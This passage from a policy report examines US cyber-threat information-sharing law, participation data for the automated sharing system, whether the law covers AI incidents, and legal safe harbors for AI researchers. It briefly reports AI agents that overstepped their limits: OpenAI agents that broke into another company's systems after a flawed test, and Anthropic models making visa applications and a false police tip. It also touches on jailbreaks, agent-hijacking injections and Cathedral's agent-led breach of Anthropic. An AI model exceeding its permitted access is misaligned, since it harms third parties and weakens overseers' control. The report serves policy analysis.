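| A lawsuit for sharing | Courts must promptly dismiss it | Covers the sharing, not the incident; anything sent to the federal government must go by the prescribed route |
| An antitrust claim | Competitors may exchange indicators and help each other against a threat | Only for cybersecurity purposes |
| A public-records request | Indicators are exempt at federal, state and local level | Does not cover the company's other records |
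| A regulator | No government may use an indicator to regulate the company's lawful activities, including through enforcement | Unlawful activities are not protected, and agencies may use indicators when they write cybersecurity rules |
| Loss of legal privilege | Sharing does not by itself give it up | – |

These limits matter more to an AI developer than to a bank. A bank's customers can sue it over a theft but not over the warning it sent to other banks. A developer whose agent broke into another company would mainly fear a lawsuit or penalty over the break-in itself, which the Act doesn't protect against.

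### Nine years of automated sharing

The best measure of how companies responded is Automated Indicator Sharing, a free system that DHS launched in 2016 and CISA now runs. Participants send indicators in a standard format, and the system passes them to the others within moments, without naming the source. The department's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (DHS OIG), has reviewed the system every two years. The figures below come from its 2025 report, *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing*.

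| Year | Federal participants | Other participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 30 | 74 | – |
| 2017 | 33 | 155 | 1.7 million |
| 2018 | 33 | 219 | 4.4 million |
| 2019 | 45 | 223 | 4.6 million |
| 2020 | 52 | 252 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 21 | 129 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 18 | 117 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 17 | 71 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 18 | 87 | 10.3 million |

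The Act offered the same protections in all of these years, so something else caused the swings. Participation peaked in 2020 at only 252 companies and other non-federal bodies, while CIRCIA would cover some 316,000 organizations. The figure of 252 somewhat understates the system's reach, because some participants were industry sharing centers that can pass warnings on to their members.

FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* describes the inspector general's 2024 report on why the number of indicators fell by 93 percent between 2020 and 2022. CISA attributed part of the fall to a federal agency that had stopped contributing because of unspecified security concerns about moving data into the system. The inspector general blamed CISA for having no strategy to recruit and keep contributors. CISA had paused its outreach in May 2022 without explanation,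 and at least one major organization learned of the system only through its own research. The inspector general repeatedly tried and failed to interview CISA's senior executives about an abandoned plan to advertise the system. CISA also could not say in detail what the system had cost in 2021 and 2022.

The federal agency's departure explains nearly all of the fall in indicators from 2021 to 2022. The total fell by about 9.08 million, and the collection reserved for federal agencies accounted for about 9.07 million of that. Outside that collection, indicators fell by 2 percent, from roughly 404,000 to 396,000. The overall drop, the most alarming number in the 2024 report, is therefore very weak evidence of how willing companies were to share.

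The loss of participants is better evidence about companies, and the inspector general's explanation fits it less well. Almost half of the non-federal participants left between 2020 and 2021, before the pause in outreach, so the pause cannot have caused them to leave, though it may have kept CISA from replacing them. CISA also moved to a new version of the system in March 2022 and switched off the old one in May 2023, and some participants may have decided the move was not worth the trouble.

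The recovery in 2024 came mostly from one company, a cybersecurity platform that joined that March and began passing on data from its customers. It supplied 89 percent of the indicators in the public collection and 83 percent in the federal one. Without it, the total would have been about 1.5 million. The totals also add the collections together, so an indicator in two of them can count twice.

Running the system costs about $1 million a month, or roughly $114,000 a year for each participant in 2024. The inspector general asked 135 participants about it, but only ten answered. All ten were private companies, and they found it useful. Nobody seems to have asked the participants who left.

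Other agencies were less satisfied. In December 2025, the inspectors general of seven federal departments and offices published the *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (IC OIG, 2025), compiled by the intelligence community's inspector general. Commerce officials complained that many indicators came without enough context to tell whether they were still relevant. One Treasury office received warnings from CISA weeks or months after the attackers had been active. Energy officials said industry partners were tired of the volume of information. DHS OIG (2022) had already found limited progress on quality in 2019 and 2020, while participation was still rising.

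Justice Department officials reported that some companies still believed cooperating with law enforcement could have bad business and regulatory consequences, and that some still thought sharing threat data might raise antitrust problems. The Act's antitrust exemption had been law for about nine years by then, but it had not removed these companies' fear of antitrust problems. They may not have known about the exemption or trusted it, or they may have had in mind information that the Act does not cover.

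The Act may still be useful. Without its protections, company lawyers might have blocked much of the sharing that did happen. Companies also share a great deal through their own industry centers, and no federal system counts that sharing. The figures support the narrower conclusion that protection can make sharing possible, but whether companies take part also depends on what they get back, how much work it is and whether anyone asks them.

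### What happened when the Act lapsed

The Act expired on September 30, 2025, as a 43-day federal government shutdown began. The bill that ended the shutdown revived it through January 30, 2026. Cybersecurity Dive reported at the time that the lapse had alarmed officials and executives, who worried that the government might be receiving less information. On February 3, President Trump signed another extension, which ran through September and covered the lapse retroactively (Wiley Connect, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, where "CISA" means the Act, not the agency). A stopgap funding bill then moved the expiration date to December 11, 2026 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*).

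Sharing does not seem to have dropped sharply that autumn, which suggests that legal protection is not the main thing that keeps companies sharing. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that exchange threat data, had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term renewal of the law. But he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations that were new to sharing. He had also noticed fewer alerts from CISA, which he attributed to cuts in staff and money.

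Daniel's members joined the alliance to share, so they are the companies least likely to stop. Companies could also expect Congress to renew the law and extend it to cover the gap, as it eventually did. The shutdown sent many federal employees home during the same weeks, so it could also have caused any fall in reports to the government. The lapse is evidence that sharing among committed companies would not collapse overnight without the Act, but it is weak evidence about what a permanent repeal would do.

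Congress has not decided whether to renew the Act. Starks (2026), in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, reported on November 2 that the House version of the annual defense bill would renew it for ten years and that the Senate version would not. The main obstacle is Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate homeland security committee, who wants the renewal to include limits on government pressure over online speech. The administration wants a simple extension. Democrats won the Senate in November, so Paul will lose the chair in January 2027, but the Act will expire before then unless Congress renews it.

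The 35 business groups behind the latest campaign argue that AI has made renewal more urgent. They rightly point out that AI systems can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders need to warn each other faster. They also say that this speed depends on the legal certainty the Act provides, which is doubtful because the Act was in force when those warnings reached the Treasury weeks or months late.

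Another change in 2025 may matter more for AI. In March, DHS ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had existed since 2006. When a federal agency regularly seeks advice from a group of outsiders, the law usually requires it to hold open meetings and publish records. The council was exempt, so companies and officials could discuss weaknesses in private. This protected conversations rather than the pieces of data covered by the 2015 Act. Conversations matter for AI because the most useful information after a control incident is often an explanation of why an agent behaved as it did, which is hard to put into a standard format and send to a machine.

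### The privacy objection

Civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the American Civil Liberties Union, opposed the Act in 2015. Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon called it a surveillance bill by another name. Critics objected that the Act lets companies share "notwithstanding any other provision of law," which overrides the privacy laws that would otherwise apply, and that companies have to remove only the details they recognize as personal. They also objected that federal agencies can use what they receive to investigate some crimes unrelated to hacking, such as threats of violence, and that people cannot sue a company for sharing their data under the Act's rules.

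The government replies that the feared abuses have not appeared. For 2023 and 2024, officials at all seven departments and offices told the inspectors general that they knew of no harm to anyone's privacy and had received no notices about personal data that should have been removed. Senior prosecutors generally could not recall a case in which information shared under the Act was used as evidence. The automated system also checks for personal data and sends anything doubtful to a human reviewer.

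This evidence is only partly reassuring, because most of it comes from agencies describing their own conduct, and the Justice Department does not track how often prosecutors use the information. People would rarely know that an agency had received their details, so few could complain. Still, the typical indicator is an internet address or a fragment of malicious code, and sharing ten million of those seems unlikely to do much damage to anyone's privacy.

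The objection would be stronger for AI. To warn others about a jailbreak, a developer may need to share part of a user's conversation with the model, and people tell chatbots about their health, their families and their work. A hostile user's identity might be directly related to the threat, so the developer could include it in what it shares. If the developer mistook an innocent user for a hostile one, that person's conversation could reach a federal agency. The user would have no legal claim against the developer as long as it had followed the Act.

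### Does the Act cover AI incidents?

Two definitions determine whether the protections apply. A "cybersecurity threat" is an action, on or through an information system, that may result in an unauthorized effort to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or the information on it. A "security control" is a safeguard against such an effort. The definitions don't mention AI, but they also don't require the attacker to be human.

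Attempted theft of model weights is the easiest case, because weights are information stored on a computer system and stealing them is an attack on their confidentiality. The developer could share the thief's methods, the addresses used and the flaw that allowed entry, even with its closest competitor, without fear of an antitrust claim.

Whether these protections let a developer share information about a hostile user's jailbreak depends on what the user does with it. If the user gets a model to reveal another customer's data, or to write code for breaking into a hospital's network, the jailbreak is part of an attack on a computer system, and the developer can share it. If the user gets instructions for making a chemical weapon, no computer system is in danger. The safeguard that failed was protecting people, so it may not count as a security control. A developer could argue that any jailbreak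 damages the model's "integrity" because it makes the model do what its developer forbids, but a cautious lawyer would not want to rely on that argument.

The definition of a threat also excludes anything that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service." Congress wanted to stop companies from treating customers who break the terms of service as hackers, but many jailbreaks look like that kind of violation. The exclusion could also affect distillation attacks, in which a competitor asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It may not apply to the largest cases, because a company that buys access under a business contract is arguably not a consumer. Daniel told Roll Call that the existing definitions could arguably cover much of what is needed for AI, but that Congress should update them, and gave distillation as an example.

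The Act covers only some of the facts in a control incident with no attacker. It was in force on July 20, when OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials and server names. These are typical indicators, even though the intruder was an agent that nobody had told to break in. OpenAI could also share the weakness that let its agents reach the internet, because it was a method of getting past a barrier.

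The cause of the agents' behavior is harder to fit under the Act. OpenAI traced it to a test with many unsolvable tasks. The Act defines a vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, "process, or procedure" that could help someone defeat a security control. A badly designed test might count as a faulty procedure, though that is a creative reading. It would also be hard to describe the scoring rules, the company's earlier warnings and most of the agents' transcripts as information "necessary" to identify a threat.

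Some control incidents fall outside the Act. Officials would want to hear about events like the visa applications and the false police tip from Anthropic's models, but neither seems to have involved an attack on a computer system as the Act defines it.

Suppose a developer finds during testing that its unreleased model can guide a non-expert through making a pathogen. Nobody has acted against a computer system, so there is no cybersecurity threat to describe. If the model is instead good at finding flaws in software, the developer can share each flaw the model finds, but legal protections probably don't cover the broader warning that such a model exists and that others will soon match it.

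| Event | Probably covered | Probably not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted theft of weights | The thief's methods, addresses and way in | – |
| Jailbreak | Those used to attack computer systems or take data | Those that produce weapons advice or other forbidden text |
| Control incident | Technical traces of a break-in; the weakness in the barrier | Most of the evidence about why the agent did it; incidents that attack no system |
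| Dangerous capability | Individual software flaws the model finds | The capability itself |

A company may still share information that the Act does not cover, as long as no other law forbids it, but doing so risks lawsuits and regulatory action. The Act is therefore most useful for AI incidents that resemble ordinary hacking, which cybersecurity agencies already understand, and least useful for those where officials rely most on the developer.

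The 2002 law might help with some of the rest. Its definition of protected information includes the results of security tests and "any planned or past operational problem," as long as they relate to an attack on critical infrastructure or to similar conduct that breaks the law or threatens public safety. That definition fits an AI incident better than a list of threat indicators does. But the system at risk has to count as critical infrastructure, which a developer could argue much more easily for an agent that got into a power company than for one that got into a website hosting AI models.

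CNAS proposes extending the 2015 Act to AI risks. Adding jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities to the list of indicators would be fairly simple. Covering control incidents would be harder, because the Act protects only lawful activities from regulators, and a developer whose agent broke into another company may have trouble showing that its activity was lawful. If Congress extended the protection to cover such cases, the company responsible could shield its account of what went wrong by sending it to the government.

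### What developers already share

The main exchange for AI developers, which the Frontier Model Forum set up in March 2025, works without any new law. The members' contract divides what they may share into three categories:

1. **Vulnerabilities**, meaning flaws that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks and poisoned training data are examples.
2. **Threats**, meaning attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission, including who is behind them and how they work.
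3. **Capabilities of concern**, meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological or chemical weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

The contract also limits members to nine uses of the information they receive, including detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards, preparing for incidents and doing safety research. Every use must serve safety or security, so a member that learns of a competitor's problem may not use it to win customers. The Forum says it built the arrangement to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law.

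Only the second category closely matches what the 2015 Act covers. Much of the first and nearly all of the third fall outside it. Six competitors still agreed to share all three, which is the clearest sign in AI that companies do not need a statute to share with each other. Few details are public, so it is unclear how much they share.

A contract binds only the companies that sign it, so one that keeps Google from misusing what it hears from OpenAI cannot stop a state attorney general or an injured company from demanding the same documents. This may be partly why the Forum began by sharing among its own members. As of May 2026, it was still exploring what it might appropriately share with governments.

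In July 2025, the White House's AI Action Plan called for a federal channel, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center. DHS would lead it, working with the federal testing center now called CAISI and the Office of the National Cyber Director. The plan borrowed the name and model from the industry centers of 1998. The new center would share information about AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, including many of the organizations that an AI-assisted attack might hit. The plan did not describe it as a place for developers to explain what their own agents had done.

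In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, dated July 15, Hersman (2026) argued for a center that would combine what companies and the government know about AI misuse. Hersman's example was the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5, which also covered Mythos, another Anthropic model. Anthropic considered the jailbreak that prompted the government's order narrow, and restored access after 18 days. In Hersman's account, the two sides had no shared set of facts and made up the rules as they went along, and trust between them was low afterward. At least three think tanks had made similar proposals.

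Hersman is most concerned about biology. Cyberattacks happen constantly, so companies and officials have had plenty of practice sharing information about them. Attempts to make biological weapons are rare, the best information about them is highly classified, and developers and the government have no established channel for exchanging it. A developer may not know which odd requests to its model resemble something an intelligence agency is tracking.

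This suggests that companies might tell the government more if they learned something valuable in return. Cybersecurity agencies have had mixed results with sharing classified information. In 2023, CISA shared 2,315 classified indicators with a small number of infrastructure companies. In 2024, it shared none because it concluded that they cost more in technology and staff than they were worth. At the end of that year, 1,991 people in the private sector held security clearances through DHS's sharing programs. Six AI developers would need far fewer clearances, and briefing a few cleared employees at each would cost little.

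### What would settle the question

The lapse of 2025 could still yield better evidence. CISA could count what each company sent to the automated system in the weeks before, during and after it. To separate the effect of the law from that of the shutdown, researchers would need the same counts from exchanges that run without federal employees, such as the Cyber Threat Alliance. If companies sent less to both, the missing legal protection is the likely reason, but if they sent less only to the federal system, the shutdown is a better explanation. If the Act expired again while the government stayed open, the law's effect would be easier to isolate.

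The Forum's three categories offer a way to test whether legal protection makes AI companies share more. The Act already protects most information about threats to models but almost none about dangerous capabilities. If protection is what matters, the Forum's members should be telling the government much more about threats than about capabilities, relative to what they tell each other. For each category, the Forum could publish the number of reports its members send to each other and the number they send to the government, without identifying any company or incident. If Congress then extended the Act to capabilities, reports to the government about them should rise while reports about threats stay roughly level. If both rose together, something else would be responsible, such as a new official whom the companies trusted.

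The easiest test is to ask companies that left the automated system whether they did so because of legal worries, poor data or the effort of staying connected. The system had 165 fewer non-federal participants in 2024 than in 2020. CISA would first have to find the companies that left, and the inspector general noted in 2024 that CISA's records on participants were inaccurate.

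## Do safe harbors bring outside researchers forward?

The 2015 Act protects companies when they share what they know. Independent researchers have mostly needed protection from the companies themselves, because the only way to test a safeguard is often to try to break it. Two American laws made such testing legally risky long before researchers began testing chatbots.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer without authorization or to exceed one's authorized access. Since 1994, victims have also been able to sue. Congress never defined "without authorization," so companies and prosecutors could argue that anyone who broke a website's terms of service had violated the CFAA. The Supreme Court narrowed the law in 2021, in a case about a Georgia police officer who took money to look up a license plate. It ruled that the officer had not exceeded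 his authorized access, because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his reason. But it left open whether a written rule can put part of a computer off limits or whether that takes a technical barrier, which matters to anyone who uses prompts to get past an AI model's safeguards.

Section 1201 of US copyright law, passed in 1998, prohibits breaking a digital lock on a copyrighted work, even if the person copies nothing. It also prohibits supplying tools to do so. Congress meant to stop piracy, but copyright covers nearly all software, so the ban also applied to locks on the software in cars, voting machines and insulin pumps. The law has exceptions for encryption research and security testing, with conditions so narrow that few researchers relied on them.

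### Sklyarov, the Boston students and the Missouri reporter

In July 2001, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, in Las Vegas after he spoke at the DEF CON hacker conference about weak security in electronic books. The charge was for supplying a tool for breaking digital locks, not for the talk. Sklyarov had helped write a program that removed the restrictions from Adobe's electronic books, and his employer, ElcomSoft, had sold it in the United States. Adobe had complained to the FBI but called for his release after a week of protests. Sklyarov spent about three weeks in jail and could not go home until December, when prosecutors agreed to set his charges aside in return for his testimony. A jury acquitted ElcomSoft a year later.

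In August 2008, three students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology planned a talk at the same conference on how to ride Boston's subway free by altering fare cards. The transit authority, which had heard about it only shortly beforehand, sued them under the CFAA and persuaded a judge to forbid the talk. By then, the conference had handed out the slides. The authority also attached the students' confidential report to its court papers, which revealed details they had meant to hold back. Ten days later, another judge lifted the order, finding that the CFAA probably did not cover telling an audience about a flaw. The students later agreed to help the authority fix its system.

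Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found in October 2021 that a Missouri state website had teachers' Social Security numbers in its source code, where any visitor could access them. The newspaper told the state and held its story until officials had taken the pages down. Governor Mike Parson then called Renaud a hacker and asked for a criminal investigation under state law. A county prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022. State emails later showed that officials had first drafted a statement thanking the newspaper.

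No court found against any of these people, but an arrest, a gag order or four months under investigation would discourage most researchers. Sklyarov's case is the weakest example of punished research, since his employer was selling the tool. The students gave the authority little time to react. Renaud, however, did everything a modern disclosure policy requires.

Surveys suggest that such cases had an effect. In a survey of about 400 researchers, published in 2016 by a working group convened by the US Commerce Department, 60 percent said the threat of legal action might keep them from working with a company to disclose a flaw. In a 2018 industry survey, nearly a quarter of hackers said they had kept a flaw to themselves because the company had no channel for reporting it, a problem that even researchers with no legal worries would have faced.

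### How governments repaired relations

The Dutch National Cyber Security Centre published a guideline in January 2013 that many later policies resemble. An organization that adopts it invites reports and promises not to take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. The researcher must do only what is necessary to prove the flaw, and must give the organization time to repair it, which the guideline put at about 60 days for software. Dutch prosecutors kept their right to investigate, but announced in March 2013 that they would consider whether a hacker had served the public interest and whether a less intrusive method would have worked.

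A Dutch court had applied a similar test a month earlier to Henk Krol, a member of parliament. Krol had used someone else's password to show that a medical laboratory's patient files were exposed. The court accepted his purpose but fined him €750 for going further into the files than he needed to and taking the story to the press too soon.

In the spring of 2016, the Defense Department ran the US federal government's first bug bounty, a program that pays for reports of security flaws. The program, called Hack the Pentagon, gave more than 1,400 registered hackers permission to attack five public websites for 24 days. About 250 of them sent in nearly 1,200 reports, of which 138 described genuine, new flaws that earned a reward. The program cost about $150,000, half of it in rewards. Ash Carter, the defense secretary, estimated that hiring a firm to do the same work would have cost more than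 $1 million. However, reviewers had to read all the reports, and only about one in nine qualified for a reward.

That November, the department opened a permanent channel that accepts reports from anyone but does not pay for them. By March 2024, it had processed 50,000 reports, or about 570 a month.

In September 2020, CISA extended the idea to federal civilian agencies, ordering each to publish a disclosure policy within 180 days and bring all its internet-facing systems under it within two years. The agencies had to accept anonymous reports, let researchers publish after a reasonable time, and promise not to pursue legal action over good-faith research. By the end of 2022, researchers had reported more than 1,300 valid flaws through CISA's shared platform, and agencies had fixed about 84 percent of them.

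Section 1201 changed more gradually. The Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, can exempt particular uses from the section's ban for three years at a time. In 2015, the Librarian exempted good-faith security research on consumer devices, cars, medical implants and voting machines. The 2018 exemption was no longer limited to those devices. Since 2021, a researcher no longer loses the exemption by breaking another law. No version has lifted the ban on supplying tools, which Sklyarov was charged with violating.

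In May 2022, the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to bring charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) over good-faith security research. Longpre and colleagues quote the department's definition, which covers testing done solely to find or fix a flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, with the results used mainly to promote security or safety. Looking for flaws to extort money from a system's owner does not qualify.

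Belgium went further with a law that took effect in February 2023. It protects researchers even when the organization never invited them to look.

| Measure | Who is bound | Conditions on the researcher | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch guideline, 2013 | Organizations that adopt it | Do only what proves the flaw; allow time for repair | Prosecution for going too far; organizations without a policy |
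| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | Defense Department | Register; attack only the listed sites | Anything outside those sites |
| CISA order, 2020 | Federal civilian agencies | Follow the agency's policy in good faith | Claims by contractors and other third parties |
| Copyright exemption, 2015, widened 2018 and 2021 | Anyone enforcing the ban on breaking digital locks | Use a lawfully acquired device or get the owner's permission; avoid harm | Other laws; the ban on tools; expiry every three years |
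| Justice Department policy, 2022 | Federal prosecutors | Act in good faith and avoid harm | Civil suits, state prosecutors, a change of policy |
| Belgian law, 2023 | Belgian prosecutors and courts | Promptly tell the owner and the national cybersecurity agency; do only what is necessary; publish only with the agency's consent | Foreign law |

The Belgian conditions are the most relevant to how government gets knowledge it lacks, because a researcher must notify the national agency to be protected. The government therefore learns of the flaw along with the owner. Under the other measures, it learns only about flaws in its own systems or whatever researchers choose to pass on.

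The Pentagon and CISA figures show that people will report flaws when asked. Money cannot be the main reason, since the Pentagon's permanent channel pays nothing. The effect of the legal promise is harder to judge, because both programs introduced it together with a place to send reports and staff to read them, and nobody had counted reports beforehand. The copyright exemption and the Justice Department's policy are even harder to evaluate, since a researcher can rely on either without telling anyone.

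### Lawsuits and closed accounts

Researchers can buy a car to test its software, but testing a leading AI model usually requires an account with its developer, which can close the account immediately without going to court. None of the measures in the table would help a researcher who lost access that way, so the safe harbors that Longpre and colleagues propose cover account suspensions as well as lawsuits.

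In a **legal safe harbor**, a company promises not to sue over research that follows its disclosure rules. It agrees not to bring claims under section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, to treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and to waive any terms of service that would forbid it. If somebody else sues, the company will make it known that the researcher acted in good faith. The company cannot promise immunity from prosecution, because the government decides whether to prosecute, and some images are illegal to generate for any reason.

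Under a **technical safe harbor**, the company promises to make reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for such research, and to restore any it closes by mistake. Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to run this. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and give them access through keys traceable to the institution, which would be responsible for any misuse. Or the company could decide for itself, as long as it gave reasons and allowed appeals with some independent review. The University of Michigan already acts as a go-between for researchers who use Meta's social media data.

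Reid Southen, an artist who co-wrote the paper, repeatedly lost access to the image generator Midjourney without warning after he tested whether it reproduced copyrighted work. Replacing suspended accounts can cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

Longpre and colleagues also observed that much of the research focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run on their own machines without risking suspension. This suggests that the risk of losing an account affects what researchers study. But many researchers also studied OpenAI's models, partly because so many people used them and partly because OpenAI often did not enforce its rules strictly.

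More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter in March 2024 supporting a safe harbor. *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) made the case to federal policymakers, noting that Congress had encouraged protection for security research but not for AI safety research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), requested by Governor Gavin Newsom, also backed a safe harbor, arguing that outsiders are more numerous, varied and independent than a company's own testers. California's SB 53, passed a few months later, protects employees who report dangers but has no safe harbor for outside researchers.

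*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and a second group of co-authors, covers what happens after someone finds a flaw. It proposes a standard form for reporting AI flaws and a disclosure program at every developer that accepts all kinds of flaws and includes a safe harbor. It also proposes a shared center to pass each report to everyone affected, much like the clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed a year later. Such a center would be a natural place for government to learn of serious flaws, which the 2024 proposal did little to help it do.

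An attempt to extend the copyright exemption failed in October 2024. Petitioners had asked for permission to get around digital locks while testing generative AI for bias and other harmful behavior, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported protecting such research. The Copyright Office accepted that the research was valuable but found that the obstacles were mostly terms of service and account suspensions, which section 1201 does not create and an exemption could not remove. This finding supports the argument that AI researchers need protection from account suspensions as well as lawsuits.

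### What companies have promised since

After seeing a draft of the 2024 proposal, OpenAI expanded its safe harbor to cover "academic model safety research," though the exact scope remained unclear. Meta and Anthropic also had safe harbors at the time, but only for conventional security flaws. Both reserved the right to decide alone whether a researcher had acted in good faith, which gave little assurance to researchers whose findings might embarrass the company.

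On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026), which runs bug bounties for other organizations, introduced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its clients can adopt. It covers testing for unwanted outputs and attempts to get past a model's safeguards. Under HackerOne's guidance, a company may not decide by itself that research was in bad faith or withdraw protection afterward. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support 'good faith' AI research* reports that adopters also promise to support researchers if someone else sues them over authorized work. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal officer, told CyberScoop that the company wrote the new terms partly because the Justice Department's 2022 policy doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research.

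HackerOne's older safe harbor, which covers ordinary security research, is on by default for new programs, but companies have to opt in to the AI version. Both are mainly promises about legal action, so whether a researcher keeps their account still depends largely on the company's own policies.

In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) began paying for reports of some safety problems that are not conventional security flaws. For example, a hidden instruction that hijacks a user's agent qualifies if it works at least half the time. The public program excludes jailbreaks, but OpenAI handles certain types in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. Its policy on security vulnerabilities also excludes jailbreaks and directs reports of them to other channels. Anthropic accepts reports of jailbreaks by email and runs bounties for flaws in the filters that screen its models' inputs and outputs.

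OpenAI's older security bounty rewarded reports of 409 flaws between April 2023 and March 2026, or about 12 a month, Infosecurity Magazine reported. These results are useful, but they don't cover jailbreaks. Outsiders still have the least freedom to look for and discuss the flaws that are most distinctive to AI models.

Getting researchers to come forward does not guarantee repairs, either. Alt Security, a cybersecurity firm, found dozens of flaws in tools built on the Model Context Protocol, an open standard from Anthropic that lets AI assistants work with other computer systems. Some of the flaws were in software from Amazon Web Services. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that fixes existed for the five flaws the firm had made public, but many of those it had reported privately were still unfixed. Publicity may have sped up the fixes,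 but it is just as possible that Alt Security waited for each fix before publishing the flaw, as coordinated disclosure requires.

### Anthropic and Cathedral

A dispute in October 2026 showed how hard it can be to agree on where good faith ends. Four former staff members of the Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's disbanded cost-cutting office, had founded the security startup Cathedral a few months earlier. Its AI agents, working under Anthropic's program for outside researchers, found ways into the company's business systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). The agents got in through other companies' business software and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

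The fullest account of the dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report based on *The Washington Post*. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said Cathedral's agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. It told the *Post* that Cathedral had spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the outside products. It also accused Cathedral of breaking some of the bounty program's rules, concealing part of what it had done and exaggerating the danger to national security. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice.

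Longpre and colleagues propose that researchers test only the systems that a program covers. Anthropic can authorize an attack on its own systems, but not on a software supplier's. If Cathedral's agents broke into machines that a supplier ran, the supplier could have its own claim under the CFAA. OpenAI's safety bounty guards against this by requiring anyone who tests connections to outside tools to obey the terms of the companies that run them. Cathedral notified the suppliers afterward, which let them repair the flaws but did not amount to getting permission beforehand.

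It is harder to judge from outside whether Cathedral showed restraint. CyberScoop reported in January that Anthropic's disclosure policy allowed only what was "minimally required" to prove that a flaw exists. Longpre and colleagues say a researcher who comes across other people's data should stop, report it and delete any copies. Opening one salary record would prove that the salary system was exposed. Reading internal discussions of unreleased technology is harder to justify, although Cathedral may have needed to show separately that each system was open. The number of records Cathedral opened would help settle this, but neither company has published that number.

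The charge of concealment is the most serious, if it is true, because a company cannot check for damage it does not know about. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* that Anthropic's monitoring had caught some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that the company cut off access that same day. Full logs from both sides would show whether Cathedral left anything out.

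Cathedral also stood to gain from publicity. It sells AI security tools, has raised $160 million and has contracts with at least three federal agencies. But security firms have long advertised what they find, and a safe harbor that excluded them would exclude much of the profession. It makes more sense to judge researchers by what they did than by whether they also hoped to win customers.

Cathedral may have broken the rules, but Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft report for the *Post* and concluded that the researchers had found a significant problem. He also thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. An all-or-nothing safe harbor works badly in a case like this. A better rule would protect the permitted testing and the report itself, but let the company object to anything beyond that.

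Somebody would still have to decide which parts were permitted. HackerOne tells companies and researchers who disagree to look to common practice, but it doesn't name anyone to settle the dispute. The federal government would be an awkward choice, because some of its agencies are Cathedral's customers and the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic earlier in the year.

Officials did get information from the episode that they might not otherwise have had. Anthropic informed federal officials, and Cathedral's draft circulated within the administration. One official told the *Post* that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, Chinese competitors might not be far behind.

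### Does a safe harbor shelter misuse?

Critics of safe harbors worry that criminals will claim to be researchers. This objection is stronger for AI than for most software. A researcher testing whether a model will explain how to make a nerve agent may type the same words as a terrorist who wants to make one, and if the model answers, both have the instructions. A company that took no action against anyone who claimed to be a researcher would protect some people it should stop.

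Longpre and colleagues rely on the safe harbor's conditions to exclude such people, because someone who keeps stolen data or skips the required report can still be sued.

That answer works well for lawsuits, which come after the event, but it is less convincing for account suspensions, because the company has to decide while the suspicious requests are still coming in. Longpre and colleagues concede that telling researchers from attackers is the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor. Approving researchers in advance would largely solve this, but it would exclude hobbyists and anyone else without an institution. An appeals process would be open to everyone, but a researcher might lose weeks of work waiting for a decision.

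Labeling researchers' accounts and traffic is an easier, partial solution. Anthropic's bug bounty rules require researchers to create accounts with a special email address and to attach their HackerOne username to their traffic, so that the company can recognize them. Attackers could copy the label, but investigators could then ask the registered person about the activity. A company could also require approval before any testing on a few subjects, such as biological weapons, and allow testing on other subjects without it.

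Bounty programs have been abused, sometimes with the company's participation. In 2016, Uber paid $100,000 through its bounty program to two hackers who had stolen data on millions of people, and a jury later convicted its security chief of covering up the theft. The conditions that Longpre and colleagues propose would not have protected those hackers, who had demanded money to keep quiet.

### What would settle the question

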